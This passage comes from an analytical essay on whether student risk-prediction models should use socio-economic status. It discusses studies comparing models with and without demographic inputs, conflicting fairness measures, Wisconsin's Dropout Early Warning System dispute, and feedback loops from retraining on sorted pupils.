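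The two models are almost equally accurate. Of the 140 pupils who won't graduate on time, the model with income reaches 64 and the model without it reaches about 62. But including income changes which pupils get support. The number of low-income non-graduates who get it rises from about 51 to 61, out of 80, while the number of other non-graduates who get it falls from about 11 to 3, out of 60. A pupil from a well-off family who has poor attendance and has recently changed schools is then likely to go without help. Baker and colleagues warn of this, describing a wealthy student who is failing classes but whom a model rates as low-risk because of his background.

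### The case for including it

The same school record can mean different things depending on a pupil's circumstances. Kizilcec and Lee give the example of grades in Advanced Placement courses, which are college-level classes taught in some American high schools. Many schools in low-income districts don't offer them. A model that treats the absence of these grades as a sign of weakness will underrate capable pupils who couldn't take the courses. With SES as an input, the model could learn to give the missing grades little weight when an applicant is poor.

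An ordinary regression with SES as one more predictor only moves every poor pupil's score up or down by the same amount. To let the same grades predict different outcomes for different groups, the model must include an interaction (a separate weight on grades for each group) or use a method that can find one, such as decision trees. A more direct solution is to add the missing circumstance itself, in this case the number of advanced courses the pupil's school offers. That avoids assuming that every poor pupil attends a poorly resourced school.

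Omitting SES can also make the scores less accurate for poor pupils. In the example district, low-income pupils with no signs get a risk score of 4%, although 6.7% of them fail to graduate on time. Across all low-income pupils, the average score is about 2 percentage points too low. If schools use the score to decide who gets help, a blind model (one that leaves the attribute out) understates the needs of the group it was supposed to protect.

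The best-known theoretical argument for inclusion concerns race in college admissions. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argued in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a preference for fairness should change how a college uses its predictions, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group, but not how it makes them. Suppose a college decides to admit 100 applicants from poor families. It will still want the 100 most likely to succeed, so it needs the most accurate ranking of poor applicants it can get. Hiding socio-economic status from the model can make this ranking worse but cannot improve it. In their empirical example, including variables such as race improved both equity and efficiency. Rambachan, Kleinberg and Mullainathan later extended the argument to regulation, proposing that model builders who may themselves discriminate should have to disclose the algorithm but face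 no other restriction on how they train it.

The argument is sound if the label measures what the college cares about and the college wants to admit more poor applicants. The first condition fails if biased instructors gave the grades. As for the second, a college that only wants to raise its graduation rate could use the same accurate model to admit fewer poor applicants. In Borgonovi and colleagues' Italian data, poor pupils with high marks in grade 8 were less likely than richer ones to stay near the top, which suggests that this is a real possibility. A model that included SES would then lower the forecasts for promising poor pupils, and those forecasts could be used to give them extra support or to reject them.

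### What comparisons have found

Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021), in *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, tested both approaches using records on 93,457 on-campus and 24,198 online students at a large American public university. They trained models on earlier cohorts and used them to predict which students entering in autumn 2018 would not return a year later. One version had 58 predictors, including first-term grades. The other left out four of these: gender, underrepresented minority status, first-generation college status, and high financial need. High need meant that, under the federal aid formula, the family could contribute less than $5,500.

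Removing the four attributes made almost no difference. Accuracy fell from 75.8% to 75.6% for online students and stayed at 83.9% for those on campus. The models identified 67% of the online dropouts and 54% of those on campus, with or without the attributes. The differences in error rates between groups also stayed about the same.

Proxies explain only a small part of this result. When Yu and colleagues tried to predict each of the four attributes from the remaining data, only gender was even moderately predictable. The result arose mainly because the attributes were only weakly related to dropping out at this university. Among students on campus, 17.0% of those with high need dropped out, compared with 12.8% of the rest. Online, the figures were 45.8% and 40.5%. Yu and colleagues say the attributes might matter more where existing inequalities are larger. In a school system where poor pupils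 are three times as likely as others to miss on-time graduation, leaving SES out could do more harm.

Including the attributes changed the order of students slightly. Online students with high need moved down the risk ranking by 60 places on average, while the others moved up by 105. That difference is about 2% of the list of 6,939 students. On campus, the difference was only 14 places out of 14,275. Adding income has the opposite effect in the invented district, where it raises poor pupils' risk scores. Students with high need dropped out more often overall, but probably less often than a prediction from their other records alone would indicate.

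Yu and colleagues regard this change as a small improvement in fairness because it narrows the gap in risk scores between advantaged and disadvantaged students. That makes sense if a high score carries a stigma, but a smaller gap is not a benefit in itself. The model is meant to direct support to students, and a needy student who moves down the list becomes less likely to get it. The new order may still be better if it reflects the students' real risk.

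They also argue that colleges should include the attributes even if this doesn't make the model more accurate, since deliberately leaving them out can amount to a "colorblind" attitude that preserves the status quo. Baker and colleagues reply that including them can also reinforce prejudice. Staff who see race or poverty listed as a reason for a score may blame the family's culture and overlook what the school is doing wrong. Both claims are about how staff interpret scores, so comparing accuracy can't test them.

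Other work mostly agrees that the effect on accuracy is small. *Should Learning Analytics Models Include Sensitive Attributes?* (Deho, Joksimovic and colleagues, 2022) used three years of dropout data from one programme at an Australian university and found only marginal effects on accuracy and fairness. The size of the effect depended on how closely the attribute was related to the outcome. Baker and colleagues suggest that results also differ between studies because Yu's team had many more non-demographic predictors than Kleinberg's, which left less for the demographic attributes to add.

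*Examining the Algorithmic Fairness in Predicting High School Dropouts* (Pan and Zhang, 2024) used a national survey that followed American pupils from ninth grade in 2009. Of the 17,332 pupils in the data, 2,714 had dropped out at some point. Pan and Zhang trained five kinds of model on information from the start of ninth grade, with and without sex and race. Removing both changed the AUC by no more than 0.006 in four of the models. In the fifth, a logistic regression, removing them raised the AUC from 0.713 to 0.744 and the share of dropouts it identified from 49% to 60%. Adding two predictors rarely harms a regression this much, so the result may be partly due to the synthetic dropouts added to balance its training data.

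Pan and Zhang then checked whether the models made different decisions about comparable pupils of different sex or race. With sex and race included, their neural network showed no difference between girls and boys, but it did show differences between Black and white pupils at thresholds below about 0.51. Removing both attributes almost eliminated the racial differences but introduced a difference between girls and boys at thresholds between about 0.48 and 0.63. Removing several attributes at once can therefore help one group and harm another.

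This study can't show what happens without SES, because SES stayed in both versions. Pan and Zhang treated SES as a "fair attribute", meaning a legitimate reason for a model to treat pupils differently, because it strongly predicts outcomes. Predictive power is a weak justification, since race can also predict dropout where schools treat pupils unequally, and few people would call race a fair attribute on that basis. The study also compared only pupils with similar SES, so its test could not detect unfairness towards poor pupils.

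*Predicting College Freshman GPA* (Sanchez, 2025), a study by the testing company ACT, also kept family income in every model. It used data on 4,711 students at ten public colleges in one southern state to predict who would average at least a C in their first year. Removing race from a regression introduced no notable bias and may have made it slightly fairer to African American students. The report recommends that colleges use scores from the test ACT sells, but that doesn't affect the comparison with and without race.

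Sanchez found that the models' error rates still differed by family income when income was an input. Among students who averaged below a C, the models wrongly predicted success much less often for those with family incomes under $36,000 than for those with incomes above $100,000. Sanchez counts this as a disadvantage for low-income students. It would be one in admissions, where richer applicants would more often benefit from an overoptimistic forecast. But if the college used the predictions to offer tutoring, low-income students would be better off, because the models would overlook fewer of those who needed help.

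None of these comparisons removed SES alone, but the model in *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics*, described earlier, became less accurate without its socio-economic predictors. The evidence suggests that leaving SES out of a college model that already has first-term grades would usually reduce accuracy only slightly. Models that score students before they have any grades are likely to lose more accuracy.

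### Inputs, thresholds and checks

A school that decides against SES as an input can still use it in other ways.

| Use of SES | Effect on a pupil's score | Effect on flags |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the model | Direct | Direct |
| Fairness constraint in training | Indirect, through the weights on other predictors | Indirect |
| Separate thresholds by SES | None | Direct |
| Checking only | None | None, unless staff then change the system |

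A fairness constraint is a rule the model must satisfy during training, such as making errors equally often for poor pupils and others. One method gives more weight to errors about poor pupils. With separate thresholds, the model scores pupils without using SES, but the school might flag poor pupils at 15% and others at 20%. Two pupils with the same record then get the same score, yet the school may flag only one of them. Anyone who rejects SES as an input because it treats pupils with identical records differently should therefore object to separate thresholds too. Checking the model for bias is the only use of SES that avoids this problem completely, and the one Baker and colleagues recommend most strongly.

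Even if the model doesn't use SES, the school still has to record it for each pupil to check the model for bias. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that discarding demographic information makes bias harder to detect and can sometimes make it worse. A district that deletes lunch status from its files for the sake of fairness can no longer check whether its model misses poor pupils more often than others.

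Poor records of socio-economic status cause a different problem, because a school may be unable to check whether using it makes predictions less fair. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied a public college in Ontario whose early warning system uses students' funding source and first-generation status as inputs. They built their own version of the model from 168,550 student records and kept those inputs, partly because postcode and first language would have carried some of the same information anyway. But the college knew first-generation status for only 47% of students, and its funding categories showed little beyond whether a student was domestic or international. They could therefore compare errors by age, gender and residency, but not by either measure of background. Nobody could check whether these two inputs, which could both influence a student's score,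 made the scores less fair. A college that can't audit an attribute has a strong reason not to use it as an input.

### Legal status

The law usually restricts the use of race and sex much more than the use of SES. The protected groups that Kizilcec and Lee list for countries such as the US and the UK include those defined by age, sex, race, religion, nationality and disability, but not those defined by SES.

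In San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez, a 1973 case about school funding, the US Supreme Court declined to give poverty the special constitutional protection that race has. The court's 2023 ruling that ended the consideration of race in college admissions did not forbid colleges to consider family income. In Great Britain, SES is not among the nine protected characteristics in the Equality Act 2010, but councils and some other public bodies in Scotland and Wales have a separate duty to consider how their major decisions affect socio-economic inequality. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights bans discrimination on grounds that include social origin and property, but it binds member states only when they apply EU law, and the EU's main equality directives don't cover SES.

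A school may be free to use SES as an input and still face a legal challenge over its effects. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, where a rule isn't neutral about a protected attribute, from disparate impact, where a neutral rule disproportionately harms one group. Ranking applicants by family income is not in itself disparate treatment by race, but it could count as disparate impact if it lowers the ranking of many more Black applicants than white ones.

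Using income to benefit disadvantaged applicants raises a different legal question. *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, examines whether American universities may deliberately use neutral criteria to achieve racial diversity now that they can't use race itself. It finds that current constitutional doctrine supports conflicting answers. A college that favours poor applicants because they are poor probably faces less legal risk than one that uses income as a substitute for race.

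## Why fairness measures disagree when poor pupils fail more often

Whether or not SES is an input, a district can check afterwards how its model treats poor pupils. Several fairness measures are available, and they can give opposite results for the same flags, even when calculated correctly, because the base rates differ between groups. Where poor pupils miss on-time graduation more often than others, an imperfect model must look unfair by at least one of the usual measures.

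### One set of flags, several measures

A new invented cohort has 1,000 ninth graders, 400 of them from low-income families. Of those 400, 80 (20%) will not graduate on time, compared with 30 (5%) of the other 600. The model gives 260 pupils a risk score of 30%, and the district flags all of them. Unflagged pupils get a score of 10% if they are from low-income families and about 2% if they are not. All these scores match the pupils' true risk.

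| | Low-income pupils | Other pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 400 | 600 |
| Will not graduate on time | 80 | 30 |
| Flagged | 200 | 60 |
| Flagged and will not graduate on time | 60 | 18 |
| False alarms | 140 | 42 |
| Misses | 20 | 12 |

The simplest test requires equal flag rates, a condition known as statistical parity or independence. The district flags 50% of low-income pupils and 10% of the others, so it fails this test. But a school that wants to reach pupils at risk has little reason to equalize flag rates when one group's base rate is four times the other's. Flag rates are more useful for showing which group the system will affect more, for better or worse.

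The equal error rates test (also called equalised odds or separation) compares pupils who end up with the same result. The district flags 140 of the 320 low-income pupils who will graduate on time, a false alarm rate of 44%, and 42 of the 570 others who will, a rate of 7%. It misses a smaller share of the low-income pupils who won't graduate on time (25%) than of the others who won't (40%). A weaker test, equal opportunity, usually checks only whether the model identifies the same share of pupils with the predicted outcome in each group.

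Calibration within groups (sufficiency) instead compares pupils with the same score, who should have the bad outcome equally often whichever group they belong to. The model meets this standard because, in both groups, 30% of flagged pupils fail to graduate on time, so 70% of flags are false alarms.

The percentage of alarms that are wrong is therefore very different here from the percentage of successful pupils whom the system flags, although people call both the "false alarm rate". The technical names don't always help, because they depend on which outcome a study treats as positive. In the Ontario college study by McConvey and colleagues, the positive outcome is success, so a "false positive" is a struggling student whom the system overlooks.

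Flag rates and error rates also change whenever the district moves its threshold. ABROCA, short for absolute between-ROC area, doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. An ROC curve plots the share of non-graduates a model flags against its false alarm rate, for every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve. ABROCA is the area between the curves of two groups. In the invented cohort, the AUC is 0.656 for low-income pupils and 0.763 for the others. The curve for low-income pupils lies below the other throughout, so ABROCA equals the difference between the two AUCs, 0.107. If the curves crossed, ABROCA would be larger than that difference.

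ABROCA needs only a ranking, so it also works where there are no scores. Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2024), in *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, used it to compare prediction models for Danish university admissions with rankings by school grades and by human assessors. But each curve compares pupils only with others in their own group. If someone added 20 points to every low-income pupil's risk score, the district would flag many more of them, but ABROCA wouldn't change. ABROCA is also 0 for a model that guesses at random, so a low value isn't a reason to choose a model unless its AUC is also decent.

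### Why the tests can't all be met

The conflict is not peculiar to these numbers. McConvey and colleagues rely on two mathematical results, one by Alexandra Chouldechova and one by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan. Chouldechova's concerns flags. Write *b* for a group's base rate, *f* for the share of its flags that are false alarms and *m* for its miss rate. Then

false alarm rate = b / (1 − b) × f / (1 − f) × (1 − m)

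In a group of 100 pupils, 100*b* will not graduate, and the model flags 100*b*(1 − *m*) of them. For every correct flag there are *f* / (1 − *f*) false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the 100(1 − *b*) pupils who will graduate gives the formula. The false positive rate is 0.25 × 2.33 × 0.75, or 44%, for the low-income pupils and 0.053 × 2.33 × 0.6, or 7%, for the others.

If the district equalised the miss rates while keeping 70% of flags false in both groups, the last two terms would be the same for both. The first term would still be 4.75 times as large for low-income pupils, so their false alarm rate would also be 4.75 times as high.

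Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved something similar for scores, without any threshold. They asked for calibration within groups and for two kinds of balance: the same average score in both groups among people with the bad outcome, and the same average among people without it. (McConvey and colleagues add equal flag rates to the list, but the theorem doesn't need them.) If *x* is the average score of a group's non-graduates and *y* that of its graduates, calibration makes the group's overall average equal to its base rate:

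b × x + (1 − b) × y = b

This rearranges to *y* / (1 − *x*) = *b* / (1 − *b*). If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the left side is the same, so the base rates must be the same too. The only exception is a perfect model, with *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. In the invented cohort, the average risk score is 19% for low-income pupils who will graduate and 4% for other pupils who will graduate.

Schools meet neither condition. No model predicts graduation perfectly, and base rates often differ widely between groups. In Wisconsin in 2019–20, according to Perdomo and colleagues, more than 94% of White pupils and 75% of Black pupils graduated on time.

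A district can meet one fairness test by giving up another. To equalise error rates in the example, it could pick about 210 of the unflagged better-off pupils at random and flag them too. The false alarm rate would then be roughly 43–44% in both groups, and the miss rate roughly 25%. But only about 5 of those 210 pupils would fail to graduate on time. Among all flagged pupils, 30% of the low-income pupils would fail to graduate on time, compared with 8% of the better-off pupils, so counsellors would soon learn to ignore flags on better-off pupils.

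### What a gap in false alarm rates shows

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that unequal false alarm rates are not evidence of unfairness. It gives the example of two sections of a class. In the first section, 2 of the 20 students who deserve an A wrongly get a B (10%). In the second, 4 of the 10 who deserve an A do (40%). According to the paper, this does not show that a student in the second section faced a higher risk of being misjudged, because a group's false alarm rate is not the same as a student's own risk. Miscalibrated marks or a stricter standard for one section would be evidence of unequal risk, but the gap in rates can come from the sections' different base rates.

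That seems right, since nobody knows who will graduate when the district flags pupils, and a flag is equally likely to be wrong for a poor pupil and a rich one. But base rates need not explain the whole gap. Suppose the district could use better records to divide the 200 flagged low-income pupils into 100 with a true risk of 50% and 100 with a true risk of 10%. If it flagged only the first 100, the false alarm rate for low-income pupils would fall from 44% to 16%, although misses would rise from 25% to 38%. The base rate is the same and the scores are calibrated in both cases. Much of the original gap arose because the model had too little information about low-income pupils to tell them apart.

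Calibration doesn't show whether a model uses any information about pupils beyond family income. If 20% of low-income pupils and 5% of other pupils fail, a model that gave every low-income pupil a risk score of 20% and every other pupil 5% would be perfectly calibrated within both groups.

The district's model favours low-income pupils if a flag brings help, because the misses then matter more. It disadvantages them if a flag brings a penalty, such as a lower class track, because the 44% false alarm rate then matters more.

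### How Wisconsin labelled its pupils

The best-documented dispute is about Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which state officials created to narrow racial gaps in graduation. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) reports that the state's education department asked in 2011 for $20 million in grants to struggling districts. The governor cut school funding instead, and the department began piloting DEWS in 2012. An early technical paper, *Of Needles and Haystacks*, describes how DEWS used only records that schools already had to keep to make predictions for more than 225,000 pupils in grades six to nine.

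The department trained new models every year for each grade, using the five most recent cohorts with known results. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21, for example, was trained on data from pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. The guide to the system on the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* page lists as inputs the previous year's attendance, suspensions and expulsions, changes of school, and state test results in English and maths. It also lists the pupil's school and "a combination of student demographic attributes", but doesn't name the attributes, which included race, gender and lunch status. Perdomo and colleagues also list features of the whole school, such as its size and the share of the pupil's cohort that is not White.

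Unlike the risk scores described so far, a higher DEWS score means a lower risk. A score of 60 means that 60% of similar pupils in earlier cohorts graduated on time. Each score has a margin of error, nearly always about 3 points. DEWS labelled a pupil high risk (red) if the score plus the margin was below 78.5, low risk (green) if the score minus the margin was above 78.5, and moderate risk (yellow) otherwise. With a 3-point margin, a score of 74 was therefore high risk, 80 moderate and 85 low.

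The department chose the 78.5 cutoff early on to get a suitable number of pupils into each category, and schools could set their own. About 11% of pupils got the high-risk label each year and 6% got the moderate one.

The main users were high-school counsellors, who used the labels to decide which incoming ninth graders to attend to first. The department recommended, but did not require, that they start with the high-risk group. Estimates of how many districts used the system differ. Perdomo and colleagues found from website records that over two-thirds of districts logged on regularly, with more use in poorer districts. In an informal survey by The Markup, 38% of the 80 districts that answered, out of more than 400 in the state, said they used the predictions. The website records are probably the better guide, though they don't show whether districts acted on what they saw.

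Schools received little guidance. "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out,'" one superintendent told The Markup. The department's guide for schools didn't mention that race, gender and lunch status were important inputs. Middle schools in the city of Racine once used the labels to choose pupils for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive pupils to a separate classroom. A false alarm could therefore put a pupil in that programme without helping them.

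DEWS ranked pupils by risk reasonably well. Its AUC was 0.80, lower than the 0.86 its builder had first estimated. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and just under 70% of those labelled high risk.

### The 42-point gap

The Markup's main article on DEWS, *False Alarm*, appeared in April 2023. It reported that an internal analysis by the department in 2021 had found a false alarm rate 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for White ones. DEWS flagged pupils it predicted would not graduate on time, and the article defined the false alarm rate as the share of flagged pupils who did graduate on time. The department almost certainly computed the share of on-time graduates who had been flagged instead.

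The first reading is almost impossible given the published evidence. Perdomo and colleagues plotted actual graduation rates against DEWS scores for four cohorts of eighth graders. White pupils with a score of about 0.35 (35 on the department's scale) graduated roughly 80% of the time, and those with higher scores graduated more often. The high-risk label covered everyone with a score up to about 0.755, so unless a large share of the flagged White pupils scored below 0.35, roughly 80% or more of the flags on White pupils were false alarms. If the figure for Black pupils were 42 points higher, it would exceed 100%.

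The article's definition has a second problem. If flags are any better than random, flagged Black pupils must graduate less often than Black pupils in general, so at most about 75% of their flags can be false alarms. The share of false alarms among flagged White pupils would then have to be 33% or less, which is far from what the plot shows.

The 42-point gap is also compatible with flags that are equally reliable for both groups. Suppose DEWS labelled 5% of White graduates and 47% of Black graduates high-risk. (These two numbers are invented, since only the gap is known.) With non-graduation rates of 6% for White pupils and 25% for Black pupils, Chouldechova's formula shows that 70% of flags could be false alarms in both groups if the model flagged about 34% of White non-graduates and 60% of Black ones.

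The Markup also reported that DEWS was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil wouldn't graduate on time. This figure does seem to be the share of flagged pupils who graduated on time. It is a little higher than Perdomo and colleagues' figure for the high-risk group, but their numbers give about 74% if the moderate label also counts as a prediction of failure. The coverage therefore probably used one definition for two different quantities.

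Todd Feathers, who wrote the investigation, said in PBS Wisconsin's *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System* (2023) that the system was wrong more often about Black and Hispanic pupils not graduating than about White pupils. On the likelier reading of the 2021 analysis, this means that Black pupils who were going to graduate were much more likely to get a red label than White pupils who were going to graduate. A counsellor would instead take it to mean that a red label deserves less trust when the pupil is Black. The finding is serious if the label does harm, but it gives no reason to discount the label when deciding whom to help.

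### Who would be helped first

Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils with the same risk, rather than the same eventual outcome, and found a bias in the other direction. Among pupils with an 80% graduation rate, White pupils had DEWS scores of around 0.35 and non-White pupils around 0.6. White pupils therefore looked much more at risk than non-White pupils who were just as likely to graduate, and a school that started with the lowest scores would reach the White pupils first. The same held at every level of risk.

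They also report that, at the same actual graduation rate, pupils who didn't qualify for free or reduced-price lunch were rated at higher risk than pupils who did. A school following the ranking would therefore help better-off pupils before equally at-risk poor ones. The ranking also placed pupils without disabilities before equally at-risk pupils with disabilities.

Oddly, this happened because DEWS was more accurate for the disadvantaged groups. Its scores were too pessimistic for nearly everyone, but more so for White and better-off pupils. Race and lunch status were both inputs, so the model could in principle have matched each group's average, but it didn't. Perdomo and colleagues say that developers of such systems should correct these disparities during training.

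Pupils' graduation rates include the effect of any help they got, which complicates the comparison. If schools had helped flagged White pupils more than flagged non-White pupils, the White pupils' scores would look too pessimistic afterwards. Nothing suggests that this explains a gap this large, but we can't rule out from the records that it explains part of it.

The invented cohort, with income in place of race, shows how DEWS could have been both too ready to flag Black pupils and too slow to help them. Suppose 60 of the better-off pupils whom the district didn't flag have a true risk of 10%, but the model scores them at 30%. The district now flags them too. Of the 120 flagged better-off pupils, 24 will not graduate on time and 96 are false alarms.

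| | Low-income pupils | Other pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 120 |
| False alarms as a share of flags | 70% | 80% |
| False alarms as a share of on-time graduates | 44% | 17% |
| Flagged at a true risk of 10% | 0 of 200 | 60 of 60 |

Low-income graduates are still more than twice as likely to get a flag, mostly because many more low-income pupils have a high risk. Comparing pupils with the same risk shows the model's mistake. It flags 60 better-off pupils with a true risk of 10% but leaves 200 low-income pupils with the same risk unflagged.

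If the district corrects that mistake by recalibrating the model and stops flagging the 60 pupils, the false alarm rate for better-off pupils falls back from 17% to 7%, and the gap between the groups grows from 27 points to 36. A department that judged its system by false alarm rates alone would conclude that the correction had made it less fair. For a system meant to direct help, as DEWS was, comparing pupils at equal risk is more relevant, and that comparison supports the complaint that disadvantaged pupils came too low on the list.

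ABROCA would not detect the problem. White pupils' scores were not comparable with non-White pupils' scores, but within each group a higher score still went with a higher chance of graduating.

### The department's defence and the pause

The department denied that the system was racist. "It's math that reflects our systems," its spokesperson Abigail Swetz wrote to The Markup, adding that the department needed tools like DEWS because the education system itself was systemically racist. When The Markup sent its findings, she replied that its reporters fundamentally misunderstood how the system worked, but didn't say what they had got wrong. The department told PBS Wisconsin that DEWS used the past to predict the future "in order to change course in the present". It agreed that labels could affect pupils and said it wished it didn't need them, but argued that schools had to identify the pupils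 who should get support.

Feathers also explained in the same interview that the department had deliberately accepted more false alarms to catch more of the pupils who would drop out. That is reasonable if a flag leads to help and does the pupil little harm.

The defence can reasonably explain the 42-point gap, since different base rates would produce one even in a well-made model. It doesn't explain the finding of Perdomo and colleagues, because different base rates don't require a model to give different scores to pupils who are equally at risk. It also assumes that the labels did no harm. Two Black students at a high school near Milwaukee, Townsend (2023, *We're Not Living a Predicted Life*) and Maurice Newton, described their shock at learning that the state used race to predict whether they would graduate. Newton thought a high-risk label would discourage pupils who were already struggling.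 Other pupils whom The Markup interviewed called the labels stigmatising. None of them had known that the system existed, so their comments are better evidence of how pupils react to the idea of a label than of what the labels had done to them.

Civil-rights lawyers raised a different objection, which García Mathewson reported in September 2023 in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, argued that a public body that treats people differently by race must be pursuing a compelling interest with narrowly tailored means. Preventing dropout may be such an interest, but the justification is weaker if no one can show that the system prevents any. This argument applies to race and would not restrict the use of lunch status. The department told García Mathewson that it had heard concerns for some time and was considering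 changes.

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction then told district administrators in a letter that it was pausing DEWS from 12 October 2023, along with a related system that predicted readiness for college and careers. It said it wanted to explore data tools that would meet the current needs of staff and pupils. The letter didn't mention race or bias, so it doesn't show whether the investigation caused the pause. Schools were to keep using their local data. In August 2026, the department still said on its website that it was evaluating the future of both systems.

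### Few studies measure the gap by socio-economic status

The Wisconsin dispute was mostly about race, and research on bias in education has the same emphasis. Baker and Hawn describe race, gender and nationality as heavily studied and SES as less studied. They cite a survey by Paquette and others of educational data mining papers that included demographic data in their analyses. Roughly half of these papers used at least one demographic attribute as a predictor but did not use demographics to test the model. SES can therefore affect pupils' scores in many models that were never checked for how it affects their errors.

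Data on socio-economic background are often available. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) uses a public dataset on university students whose 36 features include socio-economic ones. About 32% of the students dropped out. The paper audits predictions by gender, international status and the two combined, but not by any of the socio-economic features. One of the combined groups, international men, makes up 0.68% of the students. *Predicting Early Dropout* (2021) compares AUC and error rates across five groupings of university students: nationality, gender, type of high school, its location, and admission grade. The type and location of a school may partly reflect family background, but a gap between schools could also come from differences in teaching or marking.

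A few studies do compare errors by a direct measure of SES. Besides the lunch-eligibility comparison in Wisconsin, Sanchez's ACT study found different error rates by family income, and the study by Yu and colleagues included financial need and first-generation status. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a survey of AI in education, describes a test of three dropout models that recalculate a student's risk after each action in an online session. The test compared students by parental education, among other characteristics, using ABROCA and three comparisons of error rates or flag reliability, and found notable bias in all three models. The survey's summary pools the results for parental education with those for gender, first language and the home literacy environment, so it doesn't show how large the gap by parental education was.

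The Danish admissions study by Nielsen and colleagues is the most thorough of them. It used national records to predict which applicants would complete their degree, and compared students above and below the median SES. Its main models used only school grades and the programme a student enrolled in. They did somewhat better than Denmark's existing method, with an AUC of 0.685 for a simple regression and 0.696 for the most advanced model, compared with 0.646 for grade average and programme alone.

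Measured by ABROCA, most models were about as fair between richer and poorer students as the existing rankings by grades or by human assessors. One model, an LSTM (a type of neural network), was fairer than either, but it also had the lowest AUC of the machine-learning models, 0.674. According to the study, the LSTM may have traded some accuracy for fairness. However, the improvement may partly reflect that a weaker ranking leaves less room for a gap between the two groups.

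The other tests matched the impossibility results. Nielsen and colleagues could not reject calibration within groups for any model, so SES added no detectable information once a student's score was known. They did reject equal error rates and equal average scores for nearly all models and attributes, and the differences generally went against disadvantaged groups. Since a low score in this setting would mean losing a university place, poorer students who would have completed a degree would be wrongly rejected more often. Adding parents' background and everything else in the records to the models did not systematically change ABROCA, which fits the small effects others found when adding or removing demographic inputs.

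## How sorting pupils by prediction can entrench disadvantage

Fairness measures compare predictions with results, but a prediction can also change the result. This matters most when schools, colleges or exam authorities use predictions to sort pupils. A prediction entrenches disadvantage when it changes a pupil's opportunities so that an earlier disadvantage leads to further disadvantage. Suppose 20% of a school's poorer pupils and 6% of its other pupils fail maths. A model that gives the two groups average risks of 20% and 6% only reflects this gap. But if the school uses the scores to decide who may take advanced maths, and turns away a poorer pupil who would have passed, the prediction has added to that pupil's disadvantage.

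The overall effect depends on what the school would have done without the model. A model that wrongly keeps 30 poorer pupils out of a course harms each of them. But if teachers relying on their impressions would have wrongly kept out 50, the model is still an improvement.

### Records of earlier unequal treatment

An outcome label can pass unfair treatment from one year group to the next. Suppose a school teaches maths to 100 poorer pupils and 100 others, and 20 in each group haven't learned the material. Teachers fail all 40. They also fail ten poorer pupils who know the material, for handing in homework late. The records show a failure rate of 30% for the poorer pupils and 20% for the others.

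A model trained on these records learns whatever distinguishes the ten, such as a postcode far from the school, and gives similar pupils high risk scores the following year. The school puts pupils with high scores in a slower class that covers less of the course. Some of them could have kept up with the ordinary class, but by the end of the year they know less than the pupils in it.

An audit that relies on the same grades can't detect this. It counts the ten as genuine failures, so a model that gives poorer pupils an average score of 30% looks calibrated. The school would need a result that doesn't depend on the same teachers, such as an externally marked test.

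Even a fair test doesn't solve the problem if unequal treatment affected what pupils learned. A pupil whose last school had no regular maths teacher may be unprepared for the advanced course. If so, the prediction that the pupil will struggle is correct, but refusing a place prolongs the effects of the bad teaching. The school may still have good reason to refuse, since the pupil would gain little from failing the course. It could instead use the prediction to offer extra lessons beforehand, which would keep the course open to the pupil.

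Gándara and Anahideh (2025) argue in *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* that models' predictions reflect past inequalities in school funding, segregation and teachers' treatment of pupils. They used a national American survey to predict which students would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of leaving high school. Among students who did graduate, the model wrongly predicted failure for 20% of Black and 21% of Hispanic students, compared with 12% of White and 6% of Asian students. Differences in graduation rates between groups can produce such gaps even when the records are unbiased, so these figures don't show how much of the disparity comes from past unequal treatment.

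### Retraining on the model's own effects

Retraining the model can strengthen the effect, because the newest results come from pupils the model has already helped to sort. In an invented district, each year group has 1,000 low-income pupils and 1,000 others. Without sorting, 300 of the low-income pupils and 200 of the others would fail maths every year.

The district then introduces a model that predicts each group will fail at the same rate as the year before. The district places the predicted number of pupils from each group, those with the highest risk scores, in a basic class. The class covers so little of the syllabus that it raises a pupil's chance of failing by 40 percentage points. In the first cohort, this causes 120 extra failures among the 300 low-income pupils in the class.

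| | Low-income: placed in basic class | Low-income: fail | Others: placed in basic class | Others: fail | Gap in failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 0 | 300 | 0 | 200 | 10 points |
| Cohort 1 | 300 | 420 | 200 | 280 | 14 points |
| Cohort 2 | 420 | 468 | 280 | 312 | 15.6 points |
| Cohort 3 | 468 | 487 | 312 | 325 | 16.2 points |

The gap grows by more than half, even though the pupils who enter each year are no weaker than before. It would eventually settle at 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 16.7 points. Low-income pupils remain one and a half times as likely to fail as other pupils throughout this period, so a district that monitored only this ratio would miss the widening gap.

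The model also seems to become more accurate. In the first cohort, it predicts 300 failures among low-income pupils and 420 fail; in the third, it predicts 468 and 487 fail. The gap narrows because placement in the basic class makes pupils more likely to fail, as the model predicted.

Suppose instead that the class helps, lowering a pupil's chance of failing by 40 percentage points. Failures among low-income pupils then fall to 180 in the first cohort, rise to 228 in the second and fall to 209 in the third. The gap shrinks from 10 points to about 7. The second cohort does worse than the first because the first cohort's good results lead the model to predict fewer failures, so the district helps fewer pupils.

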